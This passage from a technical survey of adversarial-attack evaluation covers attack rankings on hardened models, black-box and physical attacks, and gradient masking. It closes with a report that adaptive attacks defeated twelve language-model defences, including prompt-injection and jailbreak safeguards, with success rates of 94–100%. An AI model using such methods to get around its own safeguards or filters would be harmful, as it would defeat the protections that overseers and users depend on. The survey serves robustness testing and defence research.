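The paper shows its correlations as shaded grids without numbers, so the comparisons can only be rough:

| Comparison | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|
| Same norm, different weight on time (MNIST) | Strong in $\ell_\infty$, gradually weaker in $\ell_2$, weak in $\ell_0$ between counting time and ignoring it |
| Different norms (MNIST) | Weak, especially between $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$ |
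| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | Almost perfect |
| NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, $\ell_\infty$ | Almost perfect |
| Datasets other than CIFAR-10, in general | Strong in $\ell_0$, moderate in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ |
| CIFAR-10 and any other dataset | None |
| Undefended and hardened models | Weak for images and often weak in $\ell_2$ |

Similar data thus gave similar rankings. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute the exception, CIFAR-10, to the size of its images, which have about four times as many values as the next largest inputs. They didn't test this explanation. CIFAR-10 also consists of colour photographs, and its network is much deeper than the others, so any of these differences could be responsible.

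Hardening changed the $\ell_2$ rankings most on the malware data, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Giving more weight to time made the $\ell_2$ rankings on undefended and hardened models more alike. This may be because hardening doesn't change the network's size, so it probably has little effect on how long each attack takes. But giving more weight to time made the $\ell_0$ rankings less alike, which this explanation doesn't predict.

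### Four losses

The loss tells an attack which direction to go in, and several explanations for the changes in rank depend on it. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Write $z_y$ for the correct class's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

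The logit difference skips the probabilities and measures the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

$$D = z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

CW minimises a combination of this lead and the size of the change, $\|\delta\|_p^p + c\,\max(D, 0)$. Once the model gives a wrong answer, the second term is zero and the attack only tries to shrink the change. The logit-ratio loss divides the lead by the gap between the largest logit, $z_{\pi_1}$, and the third largest, $z_{\pi_3}$:

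$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The simplest option uses the correct class's logit alone. Sheatsley and colleagues call it the identity loss.

Suppose that a model gives three classes the logits (4, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. Multiplying every logit by 100 makes the model far more confident but doesn't change any of its answers:

| | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (400, 100, 0) |
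|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 0 |
| Slope of cross-entropy in the correct logit | −0.064 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 300 |
| Slope of the difference in the correct logit | 1 | 1 |
| Logit-ratio loss | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The zeros appear because the true values are too small to store in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An attack that follows cross-entropy then has no gradient to use, but one that follows the logit difference still does. The ratio doesn't change, because the factor of 100 cancels out.

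The logit ratio needs at least three classes. For datasets with only two, Sheatsley and colleagues replaced the third largest logit with the second largest. If this was implemented as described, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal whenever the model is right, so the loss is always −1 and its gradient is zero. A quarter of the 576 attacks use this loss. On the phishing data, for instance, those attacks would have had no gradient to follow, and their low ranks would reflect the workaround rather than the loss. This may also have made the rankings on different two-class datasets look more alike.

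### Which parts work better on hardened models?

To find out which components matter, Sheatsley and colleagues compared attacks that differ in one component and counted how often one option had the smaller shortfall. They made 1,690 comparisons under various conditions, such as a particular dataset or norm.

On undefended models, the change of variables lost all 86 of its statistically significant comparisons. Adam won half of the 503 significant comparisons between step rules, and a random start helped in 51 of 83. The identity loss won 47% of the significant comparisons between losses, and cross-entropy won 34%. Even with changes measured in $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ steps beat $\ell_2$ steps in 21 of 42 comparisons. About 91% of the 1,690 comparisons were statistically significant, but each covers many attacks, so even small differences can be significant. The share of pairs that an option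 wins is therefore more informative than significance.

They then repeated the comparisons on the hardened models. These were some of the largest changes:

| Comparison | Share won, undefended | Share won, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over logit ratio, CIFAR-10 | 51% | 96% |
| No saliency map over DeepFool map, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy over identity loss, malware | 26% | 69% |
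| No random start over random start, with the backward step rule | 51% | 92% |
| No random start over random start, malware | 55% | 90% |
| Cross-entropy over Carlini-Wagner loss, no saliency map | 52% | 83% |

The paper gives the hardened figure and the size of the change, but not its direction. The change must be an increase in these rows, because a decrease would put the undefended figure above 100%. The undefended column here is therefore the hardened figure minus the change.

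### Why would hardening change the order?

The table shows that cross-entropy does much better on some hardened models. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they used cross-entropy both to train the models and to create the attacked inputs for training. In the version published at USENIX Security in 2023, they conclude that attacks using the same loss as adversarial training are highly effective. This is somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to resist the kind of attack it trained on. The conclusion is also untested, because every hardened model in the study was trained with cross-entropy. Testing it would require training some models with a different loss and checking whether the best attack changes with the loss.

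Vanishing gradients could explain the same pattern. An undefended model is often very confident, which can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss too small to guide an attack well. If adversarial training makes a model less confident, cross-entropy becomes useful again and the other losses no longer have an advantage. Sheatsley and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but measuring the size of the gradients on both kinds of model would test it. A later section covers defences that make gradients vanish without making the model more robust.

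Neither explanation has direct support in the MNIST case, because none of the 15 largest changes the paper lists is specific to MNIST. Some indirect evidence comes from the ten attacks that needed the smallest $\ell_2$ changes to push undefended MNIST below 1% accuracy. None of them uses cross-entropy, and they form five pairs that differ only in whether they use a random start. If the ten attacks that fell to a median rank of 445 were as closely related, they may all have fallen for the same reason, which would be much weaker evidence than ten independent results. However, the two groups come from different ranking methods and may not contain the same attacks.

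Random starts became less useful on some hardened models, but the comparisons don't show why. A random start uses up some of the permitted change before the search begins. This matters most in $\ell_0$, where shifting every pixel uses up almost all of the permitted change. The ranking of step rules can also change. Adam beat plain gradient descent in only 46% of pairs on the hardened malware model, a change of 39 points. This was probably a fall from 85%, given how well Adam generally did on undefended models.

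Ceiling effects could also cause the ranking to change. Suppose three attacks fool an undefended model on 998, 997 and 996 of 1,000 images. Their order depends on one or two images and could easily change with a new sample. On a hardened model, the same attacks might succeed on 380, 520 and 450 images, and these differences are too large to be explained by the choice of images. The ranking on the undefended model contains almost no information about which attack is stronger, so there is no reason to expect it to carry over.

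Ranking by shortfall also accounts for how small a change each attack needs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sheatsley and colleagues report that the $\ell_2$ attacks on undefended MNIST clustered together, with none substantially better than the rest. When attacks are that close, a small change in performance can move one of them by hundreds of places. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the changes in rank, since the rankings were very similar across trials. But the paper doesn't give the difference in accuracy between the attacks that fell and the ones that replaced them, so a rank of 445 could mean a serious loss of strength or a slight one.

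Robustness scores can also bunch together near zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that switching from a milder test to AutoAttack cut the models' average robustness score from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. Nearly all the models scored close to zero, and only the adversarially trained ones stood out. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.64. This study ranks models rather than attacks, but it shows that a test too hard for most of the models can change their ranking.

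### Most comparisons barely changed

Only 334 of the 1,690 comparisons changed by ten percentage points or more on hardened models, so about four-fifths of what a tester learns about components from undefended models still roughly applies. This is the study's best evidence against starting from scratch for every hardened model.

The best attack on an undefended model can rank much lower on a hardened one even if most comparisons between attack components stay the same. For example, six attacks might combine two losses with three step rules, where the step rules add 0, 1 or 2 to an attack's shortfall. On the undefended model, the logit ratio adds nothing and cross-entropy adds 0.5, so the best attack uses the logit ratio. On the hardened model, the logit ratio adds 4 and cross-entropy still adds 0.5. Only the comparison between losses has reversed, but the attack that was best is now fourth,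 behind all three that use cross-entropy.

Sheatsley and colleagues similarly conclude that the minority of comparisons that changed accounts for a vast difference in how well attacks work. This suggests keeping the choices that did well on both kinds of model and retesting the loss and the random start on each hardened model.

### How far do the results apply?

Most of the networks are tiny. The phishing model has a single hidden layer of 15 units, and the MNIST model has two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters. Only the CIFAR-10 network is a size that image researchers would have used for serious work.

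The study by Sheatsley and colleagues tested one kind of hardening, adversarial training with PGD. The training limited changes in $\ell_\infty$, but the most striking fall in rank occurred when changes were measured in $\ell_2$. Attacks might keep their order better when the tester and the defender use the same norm. The paper also doesn't report how accurate the hardened models were under attack. For CIFAR-10, its appendix appears to specify only three PGD steps per training batch, which would be light hardening.

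All the attacks were white-box and untargeted. Sheatsley and colleagues expect targeted attacks to rank in much the same order, but they didn't run any. Their attacks on network traffic and malware changed features without checking that a real connection or program could have the resulting values, so the rankings on those datasets may not hold for an intruder whose traffic still has to work.

Later studies offer evidence on the question but don't repeat the experiment. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested adversarial training on systems that detect network intrusions. The average attack success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25, but the improvement varied by attack type. We would expect uneven improvement if hardening changed the ranking of attacks, but the ranking could also stay the same. The hardened models had an extra "adversarial"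 class, so the two success rates don't measure quite the same thing.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports the average damage from each transfer attack tested, separately for undefended and defended image classifiers. It uses 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet, far more than Sheatsley and colleagues had. Separate averages let a tester see whether an attack's reputation depends on results against undefended models, which a single average would hide.

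Even when the ranking of attacks changes, the choice among strong attacks may make little difference to the measured accuracy. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared a single attack, PMA, with a combination of 17 attacks on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences and found robustness figures within 1% of each other. But PMA was already a strong attack on hardened models, so this doesn't show that the best attack on an undefended model would have come as close. A 1% gap can also matter on a leaderboard where the top defences have nearly equal scores.

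## What changes when the attacker sees less or may change less of the input?

The rankings so far come from white-box attacks on inputs that the attacker can change freely within a size limit. Many attackers are more constrained because they can't see the model's weights, have to produce a program that still runs, or can only put a printed sticker in front of a camera. These constraints rule out some attacks and change which of the others do best.

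### Querying a model without its gradients

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the probability that the model gives each class and can use it to estimate the gradient. The three-pixel model from the first section has a "cat" score of $4x_1 - 6x_2 + 2x_3 - 2$. If the attacker raises the first pixel by 0.01 and the score rises by 0.04, the slope for that pixel is 4. Testing all three pixels takes four queries, including one for the original image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so measuring every slope this way would take 150,529 queries. To use fewer queries, attacks such as NES and SPSA shift all the pixels at once in random directions and combine the results into a rougher estimate.

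In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the winning label. Small changes to the original image usually leave the label as it was, so they reveal nothing. The attacker therefore starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original:

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq y$$

Suppose the original is (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and the attacker starts from (0.50, 0.60, 0.80), which the model doesn't label "cat". Halving the distance to the original moves the second pixel to 0.40, and halving it again moves the pixel to 0.30. The label is still wrong at both points, but at 0.25 it is "cat" again. After these three queries, the attacker knows that the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.30. The exact crossing point is 0.267, a change of 0.067, which is twice the smallest possible change in $\ell_\infty$. The attacker needs more queries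 to move along the boundary and find a closer point.

Losing the gradient can matter very little or a great deal, depending on the defence. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran white-box, score-based and transfer attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. They allowed the score-based attacks up to 20,000 queries per image. BIM is PGD without the random start, and the randomised model adds noise inside the network. The table gives the accuracy left:

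| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| BIM, white-box | 0.0% | 48.3% | 23.5% |
| NATTACK, score-based | 0.0% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| SPSA, score-based | 0.0% | 61.1% | 78.7% |
| NES, score-based | 0.0% | 65.5% | 79.7% |
| BIM, transfer | 70.3% | 70.2% | 60.0% |

On the undefended model, the three score-based attacks are tied. On the adversarially trained model, NATTACK does almost as well as the white-box attack, while NES leaves 17 points more accuracy. NES and SPSA hardly work on the randomised model, probably because the noise in its outputs spoils their gradient estimates. Someone who tested the randomised model only with NES would think it more robust than the adversarially trained one.

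A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so more access never makes the best available attack weaker. But a particular white-box attack can be weaker than a black-box one. Against ADP, a defence that combines several networks, the black-box attack NATTACK reduced accuracy to 2.4%, while the white-box attack BIM reduced it to 12.2%.

### What BlackboxBench found

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 decision-based, 16 score-based and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 14,950 evaluations, 13,332 of them for transfer attacks. Each untargeted query attack had 10,000 queries per image. Each targeted one had 100,000, because most targeted attacks failed on every image with 10,000. In the main comparisons, query attacks could change each image by at most 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$ or 3 in $\ell_2$.

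Query attacks were judged by their success rate and by the average number of queries per success. The average can mislead on its own because it leaves out failures. Suppose one attack fools 10% of the images with 100 queries each. A second attack fools the same images with 90 queries each, and a further 80% with 1,000 each. The second attack is better on every image it fools, yet its average is about 900 queries.

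CISA led the decision-based attacks on undefended models, and MCG led the score-based ones. Both get a direction from the gradients of a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect, and correct it using the target's answers to queries. The lead of such attacks is easiest to see when the attacker may change the input only slightly. With a limit of 1/255, MCG had the highest success rate of the score-based attacks, at 31%. With a limit of 32/255, every score-based attack except NES succeeded on all the images, so a tester couldn't have ranked those attacks by success rate.

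The ranking stayed the same when Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, so 1,000 images seem enough to rank attacks on ImageNet. The test doesn't show whether this holds for other datasets. Some evidence suggests that the dataset matters for transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues found that two newer attacks, MIM and DIM, beat BIM on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. They suggest that BIM overfits the surrogate when images are large. However, they used an adversarially trained surrogate on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary one on ImageNet, so the change of surrogate could explain the difference just as well.

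Defences also changed the ranking of attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet models with three kinds of defence: adversarial training, random noise added to each input (RND), and AAA, which misleads score-based attacks. Among decision-based attacks, they rate SFA and RayS best on defended models, with success rates above 70% throughout. Both use random search instead of estimating a gradient. Three attacks that do estimate a gradient reached about 40%, and two others often failed on every image. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attacks that work on undefended models also work on defended ones. The results for MCG support this, since it stayed first among score-based attacks and lost only 10–15% of its success rate. The decision-based results fit the conclusion less well, because CISA had led on undefended models.

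How useful a defence looks also depends on the query limit. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate but left the number of queries needed about the same. Random noise mostly raised the number of queries, so it would help against an attacker limited to a few hundred, even though it looks weak in a test that allows 100,000.

### When the surrogate doesn't match the target

A transfer attacker makes no queries, so success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. As the first section showed, an adversarially trained network loses much less accuracy to an attack built on an ordinary copy than to an attack built on an adversarially trained copy. In the table above, transferred BIM leaves the undefended and adversarially trained models with almost the same accuracy. The zeros in the undefended model's column show that it isn't robust, but the surrogate was adversarially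 trained and so matches it poorly.

Zheng and colleagues looked for the cause of such mismatches by testing 144 pairs drawn from 12 ImageNet models in four design families. Attacks transferred well within each family, but results between families were mixed. For example, attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions, and Swin, which uses attention, so good transfer doesn't require a shared basic design.

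The training method mattered more than the architecture. In a test with six models, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, ahead of the ordinary ResNet-50. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that adversarially trained models rely mostly on spatial frequencies that ordinary models neglect, so a change that disturbs one kind of model has little effect on the other.

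A proposed measure of the mismatch between surrogate and target, Adversarial Divergence, compares the perturbations that fool each model. It tracked transfer success better than the models' design family did. But measuring it requires queries to the target, so an attacker who can't make any would have to guess how well the surrogate matches.

Running a transfer attack for more steps can make it less effective. Most attacks in BlackboxBench levelled off after about 50 steps, but several that use momentum did best at 10 steps and then declined. A white-box tester can keep the best perturbation from the whole run, as AttackBench does, but a transfer attacker can't because the target's outputs are hidden. Taking smaller steps or occasionally resetting the momentum largely prevented the decline.

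### A contest against unseen defences

An attacker who knows nothing about the target needs changes that fool many different models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at NIPS 2017 in which Google Brain tested this. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images. The attacks couldn't query the defences and had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images. The $\ell_\infty$ limit on the size of the changes was chosen at random for each batch from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255.

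A team from Tsinghua University called TSAIL won both attack tracks by adding momentum to BIM:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

The vector $g$ accumulates past gradients, and $\mu$ sets how much of them it keeps. A direction that helps at only one step therefore has less influence than one that helps repeatedly. In the untargeted track, TSAIL ran this attack on eight surrogates at once, four ordinary and four adversarially trained. Covering both kinds was a sensible precaution, given what BlackboxBench later found about training methods.

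The official score was an average over all opponents. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each entry's result against its most difficult opponent:

| Entry | Rank | Average | Against most difficult opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack, TSAIL | 1 | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted attack, Sangxia | 2 | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Untargeted attack, FGSM baseline | 44 | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| Defence, TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
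| Defence, Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |

The figures are success rates for attacks and accuracies for defences. The average success rates of the two best attacks differed by half a percentage point, but the runner-up did far better against the defence it found hardest. An attacker who faces one unknown defence might well prefer the runner-up. Average accuracy is a particularly poor guide to a defence's robustness because it rises whenever entrants submit weak attacks. The winning defence used a network to remove adversarial noise, an approach that Kurakin and colleagues say fails once the attacker knows about it.

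Targeted attacks transferred badly. The best one succeeded 40.2% of the time on average, and each had a 0% success rate against at least one defence.

### Inputs that must stay valid

Any set of pixel values within the permitted range is an image, but other kinds of input have to obey further rules. Suppose a record of a network connection lists 10 packets, an average packet size of 500 bytes and a total of 5,000 bytes. Raising only the total to 5,050 is a change of 1%, but no real connection could produce that record. A malware author, however, can add a large amount of unused data to a file and leave it usable. Keeping the norm of a change small is therefore not enough to keep an input usable, and it is not always necessary.

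Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *CaFA*, an attack on models that classify rows of a table. A phishing detector reads a list of features calculated from a web page. One feature records whether the page uses a certain email function, so it must be 0 or 1, but an ordinary attack may set it to 0.5. An attack may also produce a row in which 100% of the page's links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which is impossible. Even if these rows fool the detector, the attacker cannot build a web page that matches them.

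The rules for tabular data fall into three groups:

- Some features can't change, such as a patient's age or blood type.
- Each feature has a type and a permitted range.
- Features must agree with one another.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, found that of three groups of constraints, attacks enforced agreement between features least often, in 28 studies. Only 13 studies covered all three groups.

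Checking validity only after the attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose an attack that ignores the rules fools a model on 90 of 100 rows, but only 20 of the changed rows are valid. Counting all 90 makes the model look too weak, but counting only the 20 may make it look too strong, because an attack that followed the rules during its search might have found valid changes for 50 rows. Counting only the valid rows could explain why *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of tabular models, reports that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness and leads people to choose worse models and defences.

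CaFA builds the rules into the attack. It first learns from the data which combinations of values don't occur, tolerating a few exceptions because real data contain errors. It then runs a version of PGD that respects each feature's type, and finally uses a logic solver to move the result to a row that satisfies the learned rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure the feasible success rate, which counts a changed row only if the model misclassifies it and the row obeys the rules. Earlier attacks had reached at most 60% with one type of learned rule, and some researchers had concluded that the rules make models more robust. CaFA's version of PGD reached 87.6% with the same type of rule, so much of that apparent robustness came from weak attacks.

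Restricted access makes the search even harder. A decision-based attacker can start from a valid row of another class, but a point halfway between two valid rows may be invalid. For example, no category lies halfway between "married" and "single". *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) therefore adapts two such attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, so that they change only editable features and keep the values valid.

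### TabAttackBench and inconspicuous changes

Attackers may also need to avoid attention, for instance when bank staff check applications by hand. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measured both how often attacks succeeded and how noticeable their changes were. It tested FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and CW, with random noise as a baseline, against logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformers. Each model was trained on 11 datasets, of which three mix numbers and categories and eight contain only numbers.

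Four measures describe how noticeable a change is: its $\ell_2$ size, the number of features changed, whether the new row is a statistical outlier, and how far features move compared with their normal variation. FGSM, BIM and PGD succeeded most consistently but made conspicuous changes. On Adult, a dataset of census records, nearly all the rows they produced were outliers, compared with 20–46% for DeepFool and 14–34% for CW. DeepFool had the best overall balance. CW often changed very little but also often failed.

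These results depend partly on the attacks' settings. CW had only 10 optimisation steps for each value of its constant, which may be too few. BIM's success rate against one of the transformers fell from 100% to about 40% on one dataset as the limit on changes to the input grew. Any change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so the drop must have come from the way BIM searched. Using smaller steps, and more of them, fixed the problem.

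TabAttackBench's combined score is also less reliable than the four separate measures because it is their harmonic mean, which the smallest value dominates. Lower values mean a less noticeable attack, so an attack with values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 would score 0.04 and seem almost invisible, although it does badly on three of the four measures.

None of them tests whether a row is valid. PGD changed about half of the columns that encode categories, while BIM changed almost none when attacking neural networks. He et al. attribute this to PGD's projection step, but the random start seems a more likely cause. It shifts every column, and about half the shifts would fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and be clipped back. If so, the columns that PGD changed contain fractions of a category, and many of its successes are unusable rows.

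### Surviving a camera

An attacker who changes a physical object can't control the exact pixels that reach the model. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and the image varies with the camera's angle, its distance and the light. Attacks that look for the smallest change are the most likely to fail under these conditions, because they stop just past the model's decision boundary. Kurakin and colleagues note that even rounding pixels to 8 bits can defeat an early attack of this type.

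On the three-pixel model, the FGSM image (0.45, 0.25, 0.75) scores −0.2, so the attack succeeds. If brighter light multiplies every pixel by 1.2, the score becomes 2.16 − 1.8 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 0.16, and the model classifies the image as "cat" again. A change of just over 0.033 per pixel is enough to fool the model in fixed light, but the change must exceed 0.061 to work in the brighter light as well.

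The usual solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), a method developed by Anish Athalye and colleagues. Instead of raising the loss on one image, the attacker raises its average over a set $T$ of random transformations, such as rotations, changes in brightness and simulated printing errors:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient through each one and follows the average. This favours changes that work under most conditions. Suppose the camera moves so that the second pixel falls where the first used to be. Raising that pixel by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.30 in the old position but raises it by 0.20 in the new one. Most of the benefit cancels out, so the attacker does better with changes that lower the score in both positions.

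Averaging over 20 transformations takes 40 queries per step, so AttackBench's limit of 2,000 would allow only 50 steps. The result also depends on which transformations are chosen. An attack prepared for small rotations may fail in photographs taken from the side, so success in simulation needs to be checked with real photographs. Evaluations should report the success rate separately for each condition, because a sticker that works in 60 of 100 photographs might work in every frontal view and in no side view.

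Each setting calls for its own measure of success:

| Condition | Attacks ruled out | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees only probabilities | Attacks that need the target's gradients | ASR at a stated perturbation size and query limit |
| Attacker sees only the winning label | Gradient and score-based attacks | ASR at a stated perturbation size and query limit, or the median size reached |
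| Attacker can't query the target | All attacks that need the target's gradients or answers | ASR on unseen targets, both on average and against the most difficult one |
| Input must stay valid | Attacks that can't enforce the rules | Share of inputs for which the attack finds a valid change that fools the model |
| Input passes through a camera | Attacks that depend on exact pixel values | Share of photographs misclassified at each angle, distance and light level |

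## Why can standard attacks fail against a defence that a tailored attack breaks?

A standard attack can fail because the defence has made the model's gradients useless to the attack without making the model more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. Inputs that fool the model still exist, just as close to the original inputs, but following the gradient no longer leads to them. An adaptive attack, designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence, can recover a useful gradient, work without one or exploit some other weakness.

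### How rounding can stop PGD

Suppose a model has one input, $x$, and a score of $4.5 - 10x$, where a positive score means "cat". At $x = 0.43$ the score is 0.2, so the model outputs "cat". The output changes at $x = 0.45$. If the attacker may change the input by up to 0.03, PGD moves $x$ to 0.46, where the score is −0.1, and the attack succeeds.

Now suppose the developer adds a step that rounds the input to the nearest tenth before the model scores it:

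| Input | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without rounding | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Score with rounding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Answer of both models | cat | cat | cat | not cat | not cat |

The two models give the same answer for every input, so they are equally robust. But the rounded model's score is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If PGD starts at 0.43, it stays there however many steps it takes. A tester who relied on PGD would conclude that the rounded model withstands changes of 0.03.

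An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it. One way is to estimate the slope as a score-based attack does, from two points that are far enough apart. Between 0.43 and 0.46 the score falls by 1, which shows the attacker which way to go. Another way comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real model forwards but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the step $g$ changes its input only slightly, as rounding does, the substitute can simply leave the input alone:

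$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the example this gives a slope of −10, and PGD moves to 0.46 as before.

A developer can mask gradients by accident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm. The two operations cancel out mathematically, but they made the gradients numerically unstable. Attacking the model with both operations removed broke the defence.

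### Two re-evaluations of image defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The two defences that the attacks did not break were both forms of adversarial training.

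The seven masked their gradients in different ways. Some had a step with no usable gradient, like the rounding above. Some added randomness, so a gradient computed for one random choice was unreliable for the next. Others passed the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large.

One of the randomised defences resized and padded each image at random. It kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, and they considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero with the EOT method from the previous section, which averages the gradient over random choices.

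Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. The designers reported 50% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.031, or 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. The combined model had been trained against the designers' weak attack and hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

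Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers doing so rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-evaluated 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The designers of almost all 13 had already tried an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often published defences fail. But they chose them before they knew the results, and they broke them with existing techniques.

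One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer of the network. Tiny changes to the image therefore make the scores jump, and the gradient at one point is meaningless a short distance away. The designers reported accuracy under attack of 13.1% for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each of 100 steps, which cut these to 0% and 0.16%. Their attack takes at least two million queries per image, a thousand times AttackBench's limit, so a benchmark with a modest query budget would have missed it.

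Some of the 13 defences failed for reasons other than masking. One used a separate detector for each class and rejected an image unless the detector for the predicted class accepted it. The designers' adaptive attack wasted part of its permitted change on detectors that didn't affect the result. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had initially expected this defence to withstand their attacks because it was simple and showed no sign of masking.

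### Signs that the gradients are misleading

A tester can often spot masking by looking for results that would be impossible if the attacks were working properly:

- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** More access should never make the best attack weaker. Images made on another model reduced the thermometer network to 67% accuracy, while the designers' white-box attack left 80%. That gap was visible in the designers' own results.
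- **Unlimited changes don't bring full success.** An attacker who can change an image completely can replace it with a picture of something else. If some images still survive, the attack is at fault. On the rounded model, PGD would stay at 0.43 even with permission to go anywhere.
- **Many steps do no better than one.** An iterative attack should beat a single step because it can correct its course. It should also level off eventually, so a plateau alone is no cause for concern. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate has stopped rising.
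- **Random search finds what gradients miss.** On the rounded model, one in six random points within 0.03 of the input gives the wrong answer. Twenty tries have a 97% chance of finding one, whereas PGD from the original input never does. Random search is far weaker on real images, so any failure that it alone finds deserves attention.

Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing white-box and black-box attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can have a higher average success rate and still fail on images where a black-box attack succeeds.

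A defence that doesn't show these signs may still be breakable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test. They focus on defences that add noise inside the network, which can mask gradients without showing every sign. One likely reason is that the noise also disrupts most black-box attacks, so they can't outperform white-box ones. The signs also concern only gradients, so they couldn't have revealed that the attack on the detectors was badly aimed.

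### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who defend language models have often gone back to weaker tests. Many use a static attack set, a fixed collection of inputs that isn't adapted to the defence. Others run a general-purpose attack on a small budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against stronger attackers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

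The team used four families of attack: gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes and revises inputs, and human testers. They chose attacks for each defence and assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much it would cost to break. The highest success rates they report for the automated attacks were:

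| Type of defence | Defence | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 100% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI | 94% |
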